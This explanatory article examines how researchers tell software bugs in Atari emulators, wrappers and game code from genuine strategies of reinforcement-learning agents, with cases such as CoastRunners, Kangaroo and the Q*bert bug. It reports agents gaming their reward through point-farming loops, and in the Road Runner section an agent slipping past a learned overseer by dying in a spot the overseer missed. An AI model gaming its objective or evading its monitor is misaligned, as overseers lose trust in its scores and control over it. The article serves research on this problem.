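# Telling emulator and game-engine bugs from new strategies in game-playing agents

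## Where a surprising score can come from

A game-playing agent is a program that researchers train or evolve to choose inputs that raise its score in a video game. Most agents come from reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays repeatedly, receives a numerical reward after each move, and gradually favors moves that bring more reward. Others come from neuroevolution, in which a program scores a population of neural networks on a game and breeds the next generation from the best ones. Neither method includes a description of how a person would play, so agents sometimes score points in unexpected ways. The researcher then has to decide whether the agent has found a new way to play or a fault in the software.

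Several pieces of software could be responsible for a surprising score. Much of the published experience comes from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, and the Atari set-up is simple enough to examine one part at a time.

### One button press, there and back

Each 2600 game came on a cartridge containing a ROM, the game's program stored in memory that the console can read but not change. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook-style account of reinforcement learning in games, puts these programs at only 2 to 4 kilobytes and the console's working memory at 128 bytes, about two lines of print. As personal computers spread, programmers wrote emulators, software that imitates a console so that a ROM can run on another computer. *CALE* (2024) recounts that one emulator, Stella, let enthusiasts keep playing 2600 games without the original hardware.

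Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) on top of Stella, and most agents that play Atari games now play them through it. What the ALE adds to the emulator is a wrapper: the code between emulator and agent that reads the score, issues the reward and ends the episode (one playthrough, from reset to game over). Suppose an agent is playing *Space Invaders* and fires a shot. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out the path of an action through the ALE, and with the details filled in from the toolkit's documentation it runs like this:

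1. The agent picks one of 18 actions: eight joystick directions or none, each with or without the fire button. Here it picks the action that presses the button and leaves the joystick alone.
2. The wrapper checks the action and passes it to the emulator.
3. The emulator marks the button as pressed on its imitation console and runs the ROM for one frame, a sixtieth of a second.
4. The ROM's code finds the button down and launches a shot. When a shot hits an invader, the code adds points to the score that it keeps in the console's memory.
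5. The emulator hands back the new screen, an image of 210 by 160 pixels, along with the 128 bytes of memory. The wrapper looks up the score in those bytes, subtracts the score from the frame before, and gives the agent the difference as its reward, together with the screen. It also checks whether the game has ended.

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and neither did the early Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), so the same inputs always led to the same game and an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To test how well memorisation alone could work, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, gave some of their agents fixed random noise in place of the screen. Those agents still played far better than random. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore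 introduced sticky actions, where the ALE sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous input, so that memorised sequences fail. The default chance of this is one in four on each frame. According to Farama's *Environment Specifications*, the current documentation of the ALE, that was the highest value at which human play-testers could not feel any lag.

The other complication is that the agent often learns from something other than the score. Because point values vary widely between games, many researchers clip every reward to −1, 0 or 1 before the agent learns from it. In *Bowling*, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which is clipped to 1. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, report that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one at a time. A viewer would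 suspect a bug in the agent or the game, but all the code was working as intended.

### How the wrapper finds the score

The wrapper reads the score from memory, not off the screen as a human player does, and nothing in the ROM labels the right bytes. Somebody has to find them for each game and also work out what marks the end of play, as *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) notes. Farama's *Game Integration*, the manual for Stable Retro, shows how fiddly this work is. Stable Retro is a similar toolkit that covers the Sega Genesis, several Nintendo consoles and others as well as the 2600. To add a game, a user specifies the score's memory address, its length in bytes and how the game encodes numbers, then a rule that turns changes in the score into reward, and a rule for when to stop (for example, when the number of lives reaches zero).

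Each of these can be wrong without anyone noticing. Some games store 2400 points as 24. Some keep each digit at its own address and update the digits over several frames, so the memory briefly holds a score the player never had. A nearby copy of the score, such as the high score, may look right until the two values differ. The worst case in the manual is a two-byte score that the user has specified as four bytes. The score reads correctly until a later level, when the game starts to use the neighbouring memory for something else and the agent suddenly receives a very large score.

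A fault of this kind has affected published results. Many Atari games have a maximum score, after which the counter restarts from zero (score rollover). Suppose the maximum is 999,999 and an agent with 999,900 points earns 200 more. The counter now reads 100, so the wrapper subtracts the old score from the new one and gives the agent a reward of −999,800 for a good move. Toromanoff and colleagues found rollover in *Asterix*, *Video Pinball* and *Defender*. Their *Asterix* agent played almost perfectly, but its recorded score climbed to a million and then varied randomly below that. They found the same pattern in the published *Asterix* scores of two earlier agents, and note that rollover can give a weaker agent the higher reported score. Their crude but sensible remedy is to log any reward below −1,000 as a probable rollover and ignore it, since none of the 61 games they tested gives a genuine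 reward that low.

The wrapper calculates rewards by subtracting scores; a console issues no rewards, and neither does a faithful emulator of one. Toromanoff and colleagues nevertheless write that "the emulator" sends the false reward. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports the same fault in another game and locates it more precisely, in the ALE's reading of the score. Research papers often use the term loosely (Hausknecht and colleagues call the whole ALE an emulator), so "a bug in the emulator" may be a bug somewhere else. Toromanoff and colleagues use the phrase again for *BattleZone*, where some episodes never ended, and more than 20 hours of random actions brought neither a point nor a game over. That symptom would fit a fault in Stella, but it would fit equally well with a fault in the ROM or a wrapper that fails to recognise the end of the game.

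Even a correct wrapper affects the score through its settings. In easy games such as *Atlantis* the agent never dies, so a 30-minute time limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Toromanoff and colleagues judge one published *Atlantis* record, of 2,311,815 points, "almost certainly wrong" because no agent could earn that much in the 30 minutes allowed. It is worth checking how long the agent played before looking for a clever strategy behind such a score.

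### Five places to look

Many newer games, and many of the simulated worlds that researchers build for experiments, run directly on a modern computer without an emulator. They often rely on a physics engine, a component that works out how objects move, collide and come to rest, and a fault in the engine can also produce a surprising score. Different teams may write the engine and the game, so this can happen even when the game's own code is sound.

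That leaves five places where a surprise can arise. The examples are invented.

- In the wrapper: it reads the byte next to the score, which holds the number of clouds in the sky, and pays the agent for clouds.
- In the emulator: it gets one of the processor's subtractions wrong, and a ship that would explode on the real console flies on.
- In the ROM: the game checks for walls only on every second frame, so a fast car drives through one, on the original console too.
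- In a physics engine: it separates two overlapping objects with far too much force, and an agent that wedges itself under a crate sails over the fence.
- Nowhere: a racing game gives ten points for a fuel can, the can reappears after a few seconds, and the agent circles it all day.

An agent can also get a surprising score without any fault in the software. Farama's manual for Stable Retro warns that in some games a player can stand still and hit the same reappearing enemy for unlimited points, and it advises users to choose a different reward for those games. Machado and colleagues note more generally that a higher score does not necessarily show progress, because an agent can raise it while ignoring what people would consider the aim of the game.

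An emulator bug is a difference between the emulator's behaviour and the console's, so odd-looking behaviour is poor evidence of one. NESdev Wiki's *Game bugs* lists many things that look wrong on a real Nintendo Entertainment System, so that emulator developers can check it before looking for faults in their own code. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, the status bar shakes when too many objects are on screen, so an emulator that kept it steady would be inaccurate.

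### Bugs, glitches and exploits

People who discuss these cases use "bug" and two other words more or less interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. A bug is a fault in code, and it is called a wrapper, emulator, game or engine bug depending on where the fault is. A game bug is in the ROM or, for a modern game, in the game's own code.

The other two words, "glitch" and "exploit", describe ways of playing. The useful definitions come from speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible under a community's rules. *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (Ricksand, 2021), a philosophical article on what such rules should allow, takes them from a video by the YouTuber EZScape. Both are mechanics with unintended results, but a glitch is an unintended mechanic and an exploit is an intended one.

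One example of a glitch comes from *Mega Man*. If the player presses up and down together at the top of a ladder, the game briefly treats the character as still climbing even though the ladder has ended. In that state, the character can pass rapidly through solid walls. Ricksand's examples of exploits come from *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, where players find new uses for mechanics that work as the designers intended. When the hero, Link, dies, the game revives him at one of several fixed places, so a player facing a long walk can save time by killing him on purpose. A bomb blast also pushes Link away, so a player who jumps off a ledge holding a bomb can use the blast to jump farther.

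Many bugs, such as a shaking status bar, never become glitches because they don't help the player. A glitch normally depends on a bug, while an exploit doesn't need one. A wrapper bug differs from both, because an agent that gets a million points when the wrapper misreads a byte has done nothing unusual inside the game.

The *Mega Man* case also shows that a surprising score can depend on both the game and the emulator. The fault is in the ROM, but a standard Nintendo controller makes it nearly impossible to press up and down at once. An emulator that allows the combination makes the fault easier to trigger. NESdev Wiki suggests that emulators block it by default. None of the ALE's 18 actions combines up and down, so an agent there could never try it.

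Both of EZScape's definitions depend on what the designers intended, which is a weakness. In the shooting game *Beam Rider*, an agent that Hausknecht and colleagues evolved flicked the joystick left and right to hover between the lanes along which enemies attack, where nothing could hit it. They say the designers did not intend this, which seems likely. But the trick would look the same on screen whether it was an exploit or a glitch. It is an exploit if the designers meant ships to be able to sit between lanes and overlooked the consequence, and a glitch if they meant no ship to be able to stay there.

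### Three questions

Disputes about surprising scores often run three questions together:

- Which piece of software produced the behaviour?
- Did its makers intend it?
- Does it count for the purpose at hand?

Where a behaviour comes from, whether the game's makers intended it, and whether it counts are separate questions. Suppose a maze game's ROM has a gap in its wall check, on the original cartridge as well as in the emulator, and an agent slips through the gap and reaches the exit in four seconds. The behaviour comes from the ROM, and the makers presumably did not intend it. Whether it counts depends on the purpose of the run. It is legitimate, and possibly a record, in the any% category of speedrunning, where the player only has to reach the ending by any means the rules do not forbid, but it is void in the glitchless category. It spoils the measurement for a researcher testing how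 well agents plan a route, but it is a useful result for a company using the agent to find faults before release.

In the case of the fuel-can racer from the list above, by contrast, no code is at fault, and the makers intended cans to reappear and to be worth ten points. The score is still useless for judging whether the agent can race.

The designers' intentions are particularly hard to establish in Atari research, because the researchers who run the benchmark did not design the games and so cannot recall what a game was supposed to allow. This separation is otherwise a strength. Part of the case for the ALE was that other people had made its games for human enjoyment, and so could not have tilted them towards anyone's favourite algorithm. Farama refers users to the games' manuals for what earns points. A manual is decent evidence of what the makers had in mind, though it will rarely mention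 a case they never thought of.

The kinds of evidence that researchers and players rely on divide unevenly over the three questions:

- Watching the play is often enough to judge whether a score counts, because a person can see that the agent has given up on the game. It is weak evidence about which software is responsible.
- Asking the designers bears on intention, as far as their memories reach.
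- Repeating the behaviour on the original console can clear the emulator and the wrapper, or implicate them.
- Reading the code is the most direct way to locate a fault, and sometimes gives a hint of intention.
- Patching a benchmark helps to locate a fault, if the behaviour stops once the patch is in. Filtering out affected scores is a decision that they do not count.
- Repairing an engine and retraining the agent tests whether the engine was the cause, and also how much of the score depended on it.
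- Tests with bugs known in advance start from settled answers about location and intention, and so measure how well a method of detection works.
- Speedrunners' category rules settle what counts, for speedrunners.

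## What watching the play can show: point-farming loops

The easiest way to investigate a surprising score is to watch the agent earn it. Sometimes the play looks odd overall, but each event looks normal for the game. Researchers then usually conclude that the software worked as written and that the score was a poor measure of what they wanted. Many of these cases are point-farming loops, in which the agent repeats a cycle of actions for points without progressing in the game.

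### The boat in the lagoon

A well-known loop comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016 with Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect how well a boat raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

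The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and drove in a large circle there, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

OpenAI blamed the reward. Targets give points and reappear after a while, so a boat that keeps hitting them keeps scoring. This explains the footage without a bug in the game. Reappearing targets do little harm when players want to win the race, but they became a problem when OpenAI made the score the agent's only objective. The post suggests letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, having people rate its episodes, or training it on many similar games so that it learns to finish races. All three remedies change the agent's objective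 rather than the game.

DeepMind (2020) instead says the agent received a shaping reward, an extra reward that researchers add to guide an agent towards a goal, for hitting green blocks. OpenAI's post describes the points as the game's own score, and its version is safer to rely on because OpenAI ran the experiment. The two versions imply different causes, since researchers would have put a shaping reward in the wrapper, whereas the game's makers wrote the scoring rules. A clip of the boat going in circles can't show which version is right.

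DeepMind's general point about shaping helps explain why loops score well. A shaping reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that it adds points for progress and subtracts the same number when that progress is lost. If the boat gained a point for every metre forward along the course and lost one for every metre back, a full circle would add nothing to its score. But a target adds points on every visit and never subtracts any, so the boat can keep gaining points by circling.

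### A tunnel and a loop

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, describe several more cases from the University of Freiburg. They trained agents with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered versions of a neural network, let each play one episode, and combined the best 50 into the next network. They did not clip rewards, and they watched the trained agents play.

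In *Alien*, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies appear, and killed them for points as they arrived. It could not tell when the invincibility ran out. In *Space Invaders*, the best agent hit the mother-ship, which occasionally crosses the top of the screen, every time it appeared. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the best agent made a hole at one side and sent the ball through it, which scores many points quickly.

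Researchers generally admire the *Breakout* tunnel and regard the boat's loop as a failure, although both use mechanics that appear to work as intended. The word "strategy" doesn't distinguish them, since OpenAI also uses it for the boat, in a post about a "failure mode". The difference is in how the points relate to the aim of the game. In *Breakout*, points come from removing bricks, which is the aim, so a player who ignored the score and only wanted to clear the wall would still dig the tunnel. The boat's loop earns points without helping it win the race, so a player who cared only about winning would have no reason to stay in the lagoon.

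Whether a behaviour counts as a point-farming loop depends on the aim of the game. If people played *CoastRunners* for the highest score rather than to finish first, circling the lagoon would be excellent play. *Alien* is harder to judge. The item that makes the player invincible seems meant for killing enemies, and waiting where they appear is sensible, but the agent neglects the rest of the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that, without clipping, their agents pursued large rewards "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective". Shooting the mother-ship seems the least troubling case, since *Space Invaders* is mostly about shooting things that fly overhead.

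Calling the tunnel a strategy may also overstate what the agent learned. Over 30 test games with slightly different starts, the best *Breakout* network averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158. It often lost quickly with only a few points. A person who understood the trick could use it from almost any start, so a video of one successful game would give the wrong impression that the agent could too.

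Odd play can also be bad play. In *Seaquest*, the Freiburg agents took their submarine to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until the oxygen ran out. This looks as strange as the boat's behaviour, but it earned few points. A viewer needs to see the score as well as the picture to know whether strange behaviour is earning points.

### Dying on purpose

In *Road Runner*, the player runs from the Coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a point-farming loop in this game and credits its discovery to earlier work. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1, and the game then makes it repeat part of the level. Repeating it earns more than moving on, because the agent has learned Level 1 well and Level 2 takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues note that a human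 player would never get stuck this way.

To prevent deaths on Level 1, a researcher watched a new agent for 4.5 hours and blocked every action that was about to cost it a life there. A second neural network learned from those decisions and took over as overseer. Deaths stayed rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no overseer. Videos showed that the agent had found a new way to die by moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. This presumably worked because the overseer did not classify that position as dangerous. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples and retrained the overseer, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

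The training records also contained a clue. Deaths had spiked several times earlier in training, but Saunders and colleagues did not count those spikes as the exploit because the reward fell during them. Comparing deaths with reward is a useful check before watching any play. If an agent dies more often and also scores more, it is probably gaining the extra points by dying.

Researchers can rarely watch all of an agent's play, so they mostly watch samples. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing an agent for 100 million frames would take a person at least a year. Samples work well for finding loops, because an agent that has learned one spends much of its time in it. A glitch that an agent uses once in a hundred games could easily go unnoticed.

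### The kangaroo that stays downstairs

In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and hit monkeys, because this brings more reward than climbing. They saw more than a video would show because their agents chose actions using a readable tree of rules about things like the distance between two objects. When they added a reward based on the mother's distance from the joey, these agents completed the level. Ordinary agents scored fairly well without completing it.

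It is less clear whether the loop goes against the designers' intentions. Delfosse and colleagues take the aim of the game from a description on a retro-games website. The description in *OCAtari* (2023), a toolkit that identifies the objects in Atari games, instead begins by saying that the object is "to score as many points as you can" while rescuing the baby, and it lists punching monkeys among the player's tasks. By that account, the agent is doing part of what the player is meant to do. *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified version of the ALE, offers an optional rule that gives a negative reward for punching monkeys. A researcher can reasonably use this rule to change what counts, but its existence is not evidence that the original scoring was faulty.

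A second experiment suggests that the reward was only part of the problem. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered games by overwriting bytes in the console's memory during play. They removed the monkeys and the deadly coconuts from *Kangaroo*. The average human score rose from 2,344 to 12,200 because players could reach the end of the level safely, while the score of agents trained on the original game fell from 1,838 to 0.

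That drop alone could mean that the agents knew only how to punch. But agents trained from the start without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0, even with nothing to distract them from climbing. They probably never reached a reward, and so had nothing to learn from. They trained for only 10 million frames, and longer training might have changed the result. Still, this explanation agrees with Toromanoff and colleagues, who blame poor exploration for their own agent's failure to leave the first level of *Kangaroo*. They add that reward clipping may make the problem worse by shrinking any larger reward for reaching the next level.

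So the boat and the kangaroo probably loop for different reasons. The boat earned more points in the lagoon than it could have by racing. The kangaroo seems to have kept collecting small rewards because it never found the larger ones. The two loops look much the same on video, and only a change to the game suggested the difference.

### When the clock stops

Toromanoff and colleagues found similar loops in *Bank Heist*, *Elevator Action*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*. In *Bank Heist*, a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, so the agent kept collecting it until time ran out. Whether a loop like this scores more than normal play can depend on how long the researcher lets an episode last.

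Suppose a hypothetical game can be played in three ways. A safe loop earns 200 points a minute for as long as the episode lasts. Ordinary play earns 600 points a minute, but the agent loses its last life after 8 minutes. A long route earns nothing for 10 minutes and 500 points a minute after that.

| Way of playing | Score with a 5-minute limit | Score with a 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe loop | 1,000 | 6,000 |
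| Ordinary play | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Long route | 0 | 10,000 |

With a 5-minute limit, ordinary play easily outscores the loop, and a researcher might never learn that the loop exists. Ordinary play can earn at most 600 × 8 = 4,800 points. The loop earns 200 points a minute and passes that total after 24 minutes, so it wins with a 30-minute limit. The long route beats both, but an agent has to play for 10 minutes without scoring to discover it. A short limit can therefore hide one loop and make another look better than play that would eventually overtake it.

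This arithmetic applies most directly to agents like those from Freiburg, because an evolution strategy compares networks by their score for a whole episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues capped episodes at 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of play if each step covers four frames. Most reinforcement learning agents discount later rewards. Saunders and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for *Road Runner*, so a reward 100 steps ahead counted for 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent of its value, and one 1,000 steps ahead counted for almost nothing. Points available in the 24th minute therefore have almost no effect on what such an agent does in the 8th. It stays in a loop because the next few points are close, and the time limit mainly affects the score researchers report.

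### Human records as a yardstick

Published time limits vary widely. Machado and colleagues stopped episodes after 5 minutes, while most of the work that Toromanoff and colleagues reviewed in 2019 allowed 30. Even 30 minutes was too short for some comparisons. On *Atlantis* and *Video Pinball*, three leading agents scored almost the same because all three were still playing when time ran out. Human players had set their records over several hours, so agents limited to 30 minutes had no fair chance of matching them.

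Toromanoff and colleagues therefore proposed removing the time limit, with a practical maximum of 100 hours, and ending an episode only after 5 minutes without reward. This rule ends games that hang, but it cannot stop a loop that keeps producing rewards. In the invented game above, the safe loop would collect 1.2 million points in 100 hours.

They also replaced the usual human baseline, which came from a player they regard as a beginner, with world records. On their scale a random player gets 0 percent and the record holder 100 percent:

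relative score = (agent's score − random score) / |record − random score|

In *Kangaroo*, their figures are 54 points for random play, 3,035 for the older human baseline and 1,424,600 for the record. The agents in *HackAtari* averaged 1,838, which would be about 60 percent on the old scale and about 0.13 percent on the new one. The test conditions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the same agents look like decent players on the old scale and beginners on the new one. The record also suggests that far more points are available in *Kangaroo* than the agents found on the bottom floor. However, the score doesn't show how the record holder earned it, and that player may also have spent hours punching monkeys.

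With a 5-minute limit, the strongest agent that Toromanoff and colleagues tested reached a median of 2.61 percent of the record scale and beat none of the 58 known human records. With a 30-minute limit, its median was 2.81 percent and it beat one record. With no limit, its median was 3.13 percent and it beat four. The time limit alone caused these differences. In *Atlantis*, *Defender* and *Asteroids*, the agent was still scoring after 100 hours, so it beat the human record through endurance as much as skill.

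Later evaluations have used different measures. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) extended the world-record baseline to all 57 games in the usual benchmark and argued that the agents of the time were far from superhuman. One of the two 2024 studies by Delfosse's group reported human-normalised scores and, for *Kangaroo*, whether the agent completed the level. The other recruited human players and compared them with agents on both original and altered games. Neither study used records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also uses altered versions of Atari games. Level completion seems the most useful of these measures for detecting loops, because an agent cannot raise it by farming points.

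### The same picture from different causes

A video can show that play is odd, but not whether a fault caused it, or which one. The *CoastRunners* footage, like that of the hovering ship in *Beam Rider*, doesn't show what the designers intended. A faulty timer could have brought the targets back early, and the boat would still have circled the lagoon. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible, since reappearing targets are common in games, but its post does not mention anyone checking the code or asking the game's makers.

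The inference gets weaker as the events on screen get stranger, as when a physics engine throws an agent across a room. Another example is *Q\*bert*, where the Freiburg team attributed one of two odd solutions to a bug without knowing why it worked. Ordinary-looking play can also mislead, as it did when score rollover corrupted the results in *Asterix*.

Showing the agent's running total of unclipped rewards next to the on-screen score partly solves this. If the two differ, the wrapper is the first thing to check. If they match, the wrapper is probably reading the score correctly, and the cause is more likely in the emulator or the game. A viewer can't tell which by watching, because they see the game only through the emulator.

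## Repeating the behaviour on the original console: Q*bert

If a player can repeat a strange result on a real console, the emulator did not cause it. The fullest known example of this test began in February 2018, when Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that their agents had found two strange ways to score in *Q\*bert*. About a month later a hobbyist repeated one of them on his own console, and in 2020 another hobbyist proposed an explanation based on a single byte of memory.

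### The game and its port

Warren Davis designed and programmed *Q\*bert* as an arcade game. The agents played the Atari 2600 version, which the online catalogues Pixelated Arcade and Atarimania credit to Dave Hampton. According to Arcade History, this version's pyramid has six rows instead of the arcade game's seven, and three of the enemies are missing.

The player moves Q\*bert from cube to cube to change the colour of the whole pyramid. According to Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1983), the player earns 25 points for each cube changed to its final colour and a 3,100-point bonus for each completed pyramid, after which a new pyramid appears. The pyramid has six rows with 21 cubes in total, so an ordinary first round is worth 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points, plus any points earned from the other characters.

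The main enemy is Coily, a purple snake who chases Q\*bert around the pyramid. According to the manual, the player can get rid of Coily only by luring him to the edge and escaping on a flying disc, so that Coily falls. This earns 500 points. If Q\*bert hops off the edge without a disc, the player loses one of four lives.

### Nearly a million points

In the higher-scoring of the agents' two solutions, the agent first completes the pyramid as usual. It then hops around, apparently at random, while the cubes blink and the score climbs, and the next round never starts. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the score came close to 1 million within their time limit, about as much as 270 ordinary first rounds. They call this an "in-game bug" that works "for a reason unknown to us". They turned out to be right that the fault was in the game, but they gave no evidence to rule out the emulator.

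The trick often failed. The team tested the network in 30 games, each starting with up to 30 idle moves before the agent took over, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The published result is a mean of 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050. Suppose that the eight successful games all scored H and the other 22 all scored L. Then:

(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

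The square root is about 0.442, so H and L are about 979,000 points apart, which makes H roughly 981,000 and L roughly 2,100. (Another common formula for the standard deviation divides by 29 instead of 30, and gives 969,000 and 6,500.) Two clusters of games, one near a million and one at a few thousand, therefore reproduce the published mean and standard deviation. Probably no game ended near the mean of 263,242. In a typical game, this record-breaking network probably did worse than the team's second-best *Q\*bert* network, which averaged 16,673 points with scores that hardly varied.

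The total is slightly puzzling because of score rollover. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes. They explain that the game's counter goes no higher than 99,999 and rolled over many times during the run. If the wrapper had only subtracted the previous score from the current one, the penalty at each rollover would have kept the total from passing 99,999. So the wrapper must have read a longer number than the five digits they describe, or corrected for the rollovers.

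If that longer number had six digits, its maximum would be just below a million, where Toromanoff and colleagues saw scores roll over in three other games. The reported score may therefore be close to the highest the wrapper could record. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention only the time limit.

### What the designer could establish

*A video game-playing AI beat Q\*bert...* (The Verge, 2018) reports that Miles Brundage, an AI researcher, shared the passage on Twitter, and that Tom Simonite, a reporter for *Wired*, asked Davis whether he had ever seen the bug. Davis said he had not worked on that version. He said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but doubted that the arcade game would do the same.

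This is reasonable evidence about intention, because Davis invented the game and would know that a finished pyramid is supposed to lead to a new one. However, the port's manual gives the same rule, and it describes the program the agent was actually playing.

His remark doesn't help locate the fault. He was probably right about the arcade game, since Hampton wrote a different program for a different machine, but the fault could still be in Hampton's ROM or in the emulator. Hampton would have been a better person to ask, although if he had known about the bug in 1983, he would probably have fixed it.

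Some coverage strengthened Davis's remark. Silicon UK's *'Evolutionary' AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* reports that he "confirmed" that the agent found something unintended. Sanders, in *AI Re-Invents Rules To Beat Classic Arcade Game Qbert*, writes that Davis blamed a combination of emulation software and the AI, but he does not do so in the remark that other outlets quoted. Lehman and colleagues write that even the "original developers" did not know of the bug, though they add that those developers had made a different version. Davis didn't write the version with the bug, so it isn't surprising that he was unaware of it.

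Reporters also disagreed about what the agent had played. The Verge called the games "desktop ports" of Atari titles, and Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, wrote of a "PC port". The BBC, in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, wrote that the researchers used "an updated version of the game". If any of these descriptions were right, the agent played a newer program by a different programmer instead of the one on the 1983 cartridge. A bug in that program would not be evidence of a bug in the cartridge, so there would be no point in testing for it on an old console.

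The agent played the cartridge's own program in an emulator. Chrabaszcz and colleagues took their games from OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments that ran Atari games through the ALE. Hampton's game is correctly called a port because it adapted the arcade game for the 2600, but nobody had rewritten it for a desktop computer.

### Players try it for themselves

People who still owned the console were best placed to check. LS650 (2018) opened a discussion on AtariAge, a forum for Atari players, on 28 February, and mckafka99 (2018) opened another the next day. In both, the member jaybird3rd soon asked whether a human player could reproduce the behaviour on a real Atari 2600.

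Many players suspected the emulator. Atariboy, an AtariAge member, thought faulty emulation was more likely than an agent clever enough to deliberately lose three lives in quick succession, finish the pyramid on its last one and then trigger something nobody had seen. He had noticed similar oddities on a Flashback, a modern retro console, where *Battlezone* once continued after his last life with an invulnerable tank. A reader of Slashdot (2018) argued that people had played the cartridge "to death" without ever seeing such a thing. R.Cade, another AtariAge member, tried to move after completing the level but couldn't, and also wondered about the emulator.

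Failure to find or reproduce a bug on the original console is only weak evidence that the emulator caused it. If the bug depends on exact timing and an enemy's position, thousands of players can miss it for decades, and a player who deliberately tries to trigger it can easily fail. A single success on a console is therefore far more informative than many failures.

Two members remembered seeing the blinking pyramid. Mr SQL had seen it once on real hardware but did not know how he had triggered it. FujiSkunk had seen it often enough to be sure that it was a bug in the game. He used to pull on the joystick while the game was counting up the end-of-level bonus, to get a quick start on the next level, and sometimes Q\*bert jumped off the bottom of the pyramid instead. The next level would then begin in a completely different colour. He was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the pyramid when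 the level ended. Memories from decades ago are weak evidence, especially when people report them after watching the agent's video, but FujiSkunk's included specific conditions that somebody could test.

Another member, CapitanClassic, guessed that the bug might require pressing opposite joystick directions at once, such as up and down. That can't explain the agent's success, because the ALE does not offer such combinations.

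On 28 March a member called gsampson35 announced that the answer had been found, and a few days later he pointed to a video of himself triggering the bug on his own console. He copied the agent's route, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. Q\*bert could then hop around the bottom two rows while the pyramid stayed on screen.

The Atari Compendium, a website that catalogues bugs and oddities in Atari games, credits Glen Sampson among others and reports that the pause lets the player stay on the finished pyramid and keep scoring. When a player repeats the agent's moves without the pause, a red Coily appears, the empty pyramid disappears, and the next round starts normally. This happens both on a real console with a cartridge and in Stella. The Compendium adds that a player who stays on the finished pyramid can climb higher by jumping when Q\*bert's cube is blue, or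 return the game to normal by jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left. If Q\*bert reaches the top, a black Coily appears among garbled graphics and the round resets.

Sampson's video, unlike the footage of the agent, shows that the fault is in the ROM, because his console used no emulator or wrapper. He started from the agent's own route and got the same blinking pyramid, so he very likely triggered the same bug. He played by hand, whereas speedrunners verify tool-assisted runs on a console by replaying a recorded file of inputs. His video therefore shows that the cartridge can behave this way, which is enough to rule out the emulator as the cause, but it doesn't show that the agent's exact inputs would produce the same game on a console. The pause also probably explains R.Cade's failure.

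### A snake in the seventh row

In July 2020, an AtariAge member called ChildOfCv posted in LS650's discussion with a theory of how the fault in the ROM works. It concerns the byte at memory address $D0 (hexadecimal for 208), which holds the timer for the bonus at the end of a round. The round ends when the timer reaches zero.

The bytes just before $D0 hold a list of horizontal positions, which the game uses to draw the objects that come down the pyramid. The list leaves out the top row, because objects always land on the second row and roll down from there. That leaves rows 2 to 6. If the game had a seventh row, its entry would fall exactly on the timer. In ChildOfCv's account, the bug then happens like this:

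1. Coily moves by counting down through 14 animation states. At state 7 the game picks his next cube, one step closer to Q\*bert. At state 0 it moves him there.
2. When the player completes the pyramid, the game sets Coily's state to 32. Any state above 14 keeps him still until the count comes down again.
3. Suppose Coily has passed state 7 but has not yet reached 0. The game has already picked a cube for him, and now the count passes 7 a second time. The game picks again before it has made the first move, so the two steps add up and Coily travels two rows at once.
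4. In the agent's game, Q\*bert was in the bottom row when the round ended and Coily was just above him, in row 5. Two steps down put Coily in row 7, which does not exist.
5. The game stores Coily's horizontal position in the entry for row 7, which is really the timer at $D0. It keeps doing this, so the timer never reaches zero and the round never ends.
6. Row 7 has no position on the screen, so Coily disappears from view. The game also can't compare his height with Q\*bert's to decide where he should go next, and he never leaves.

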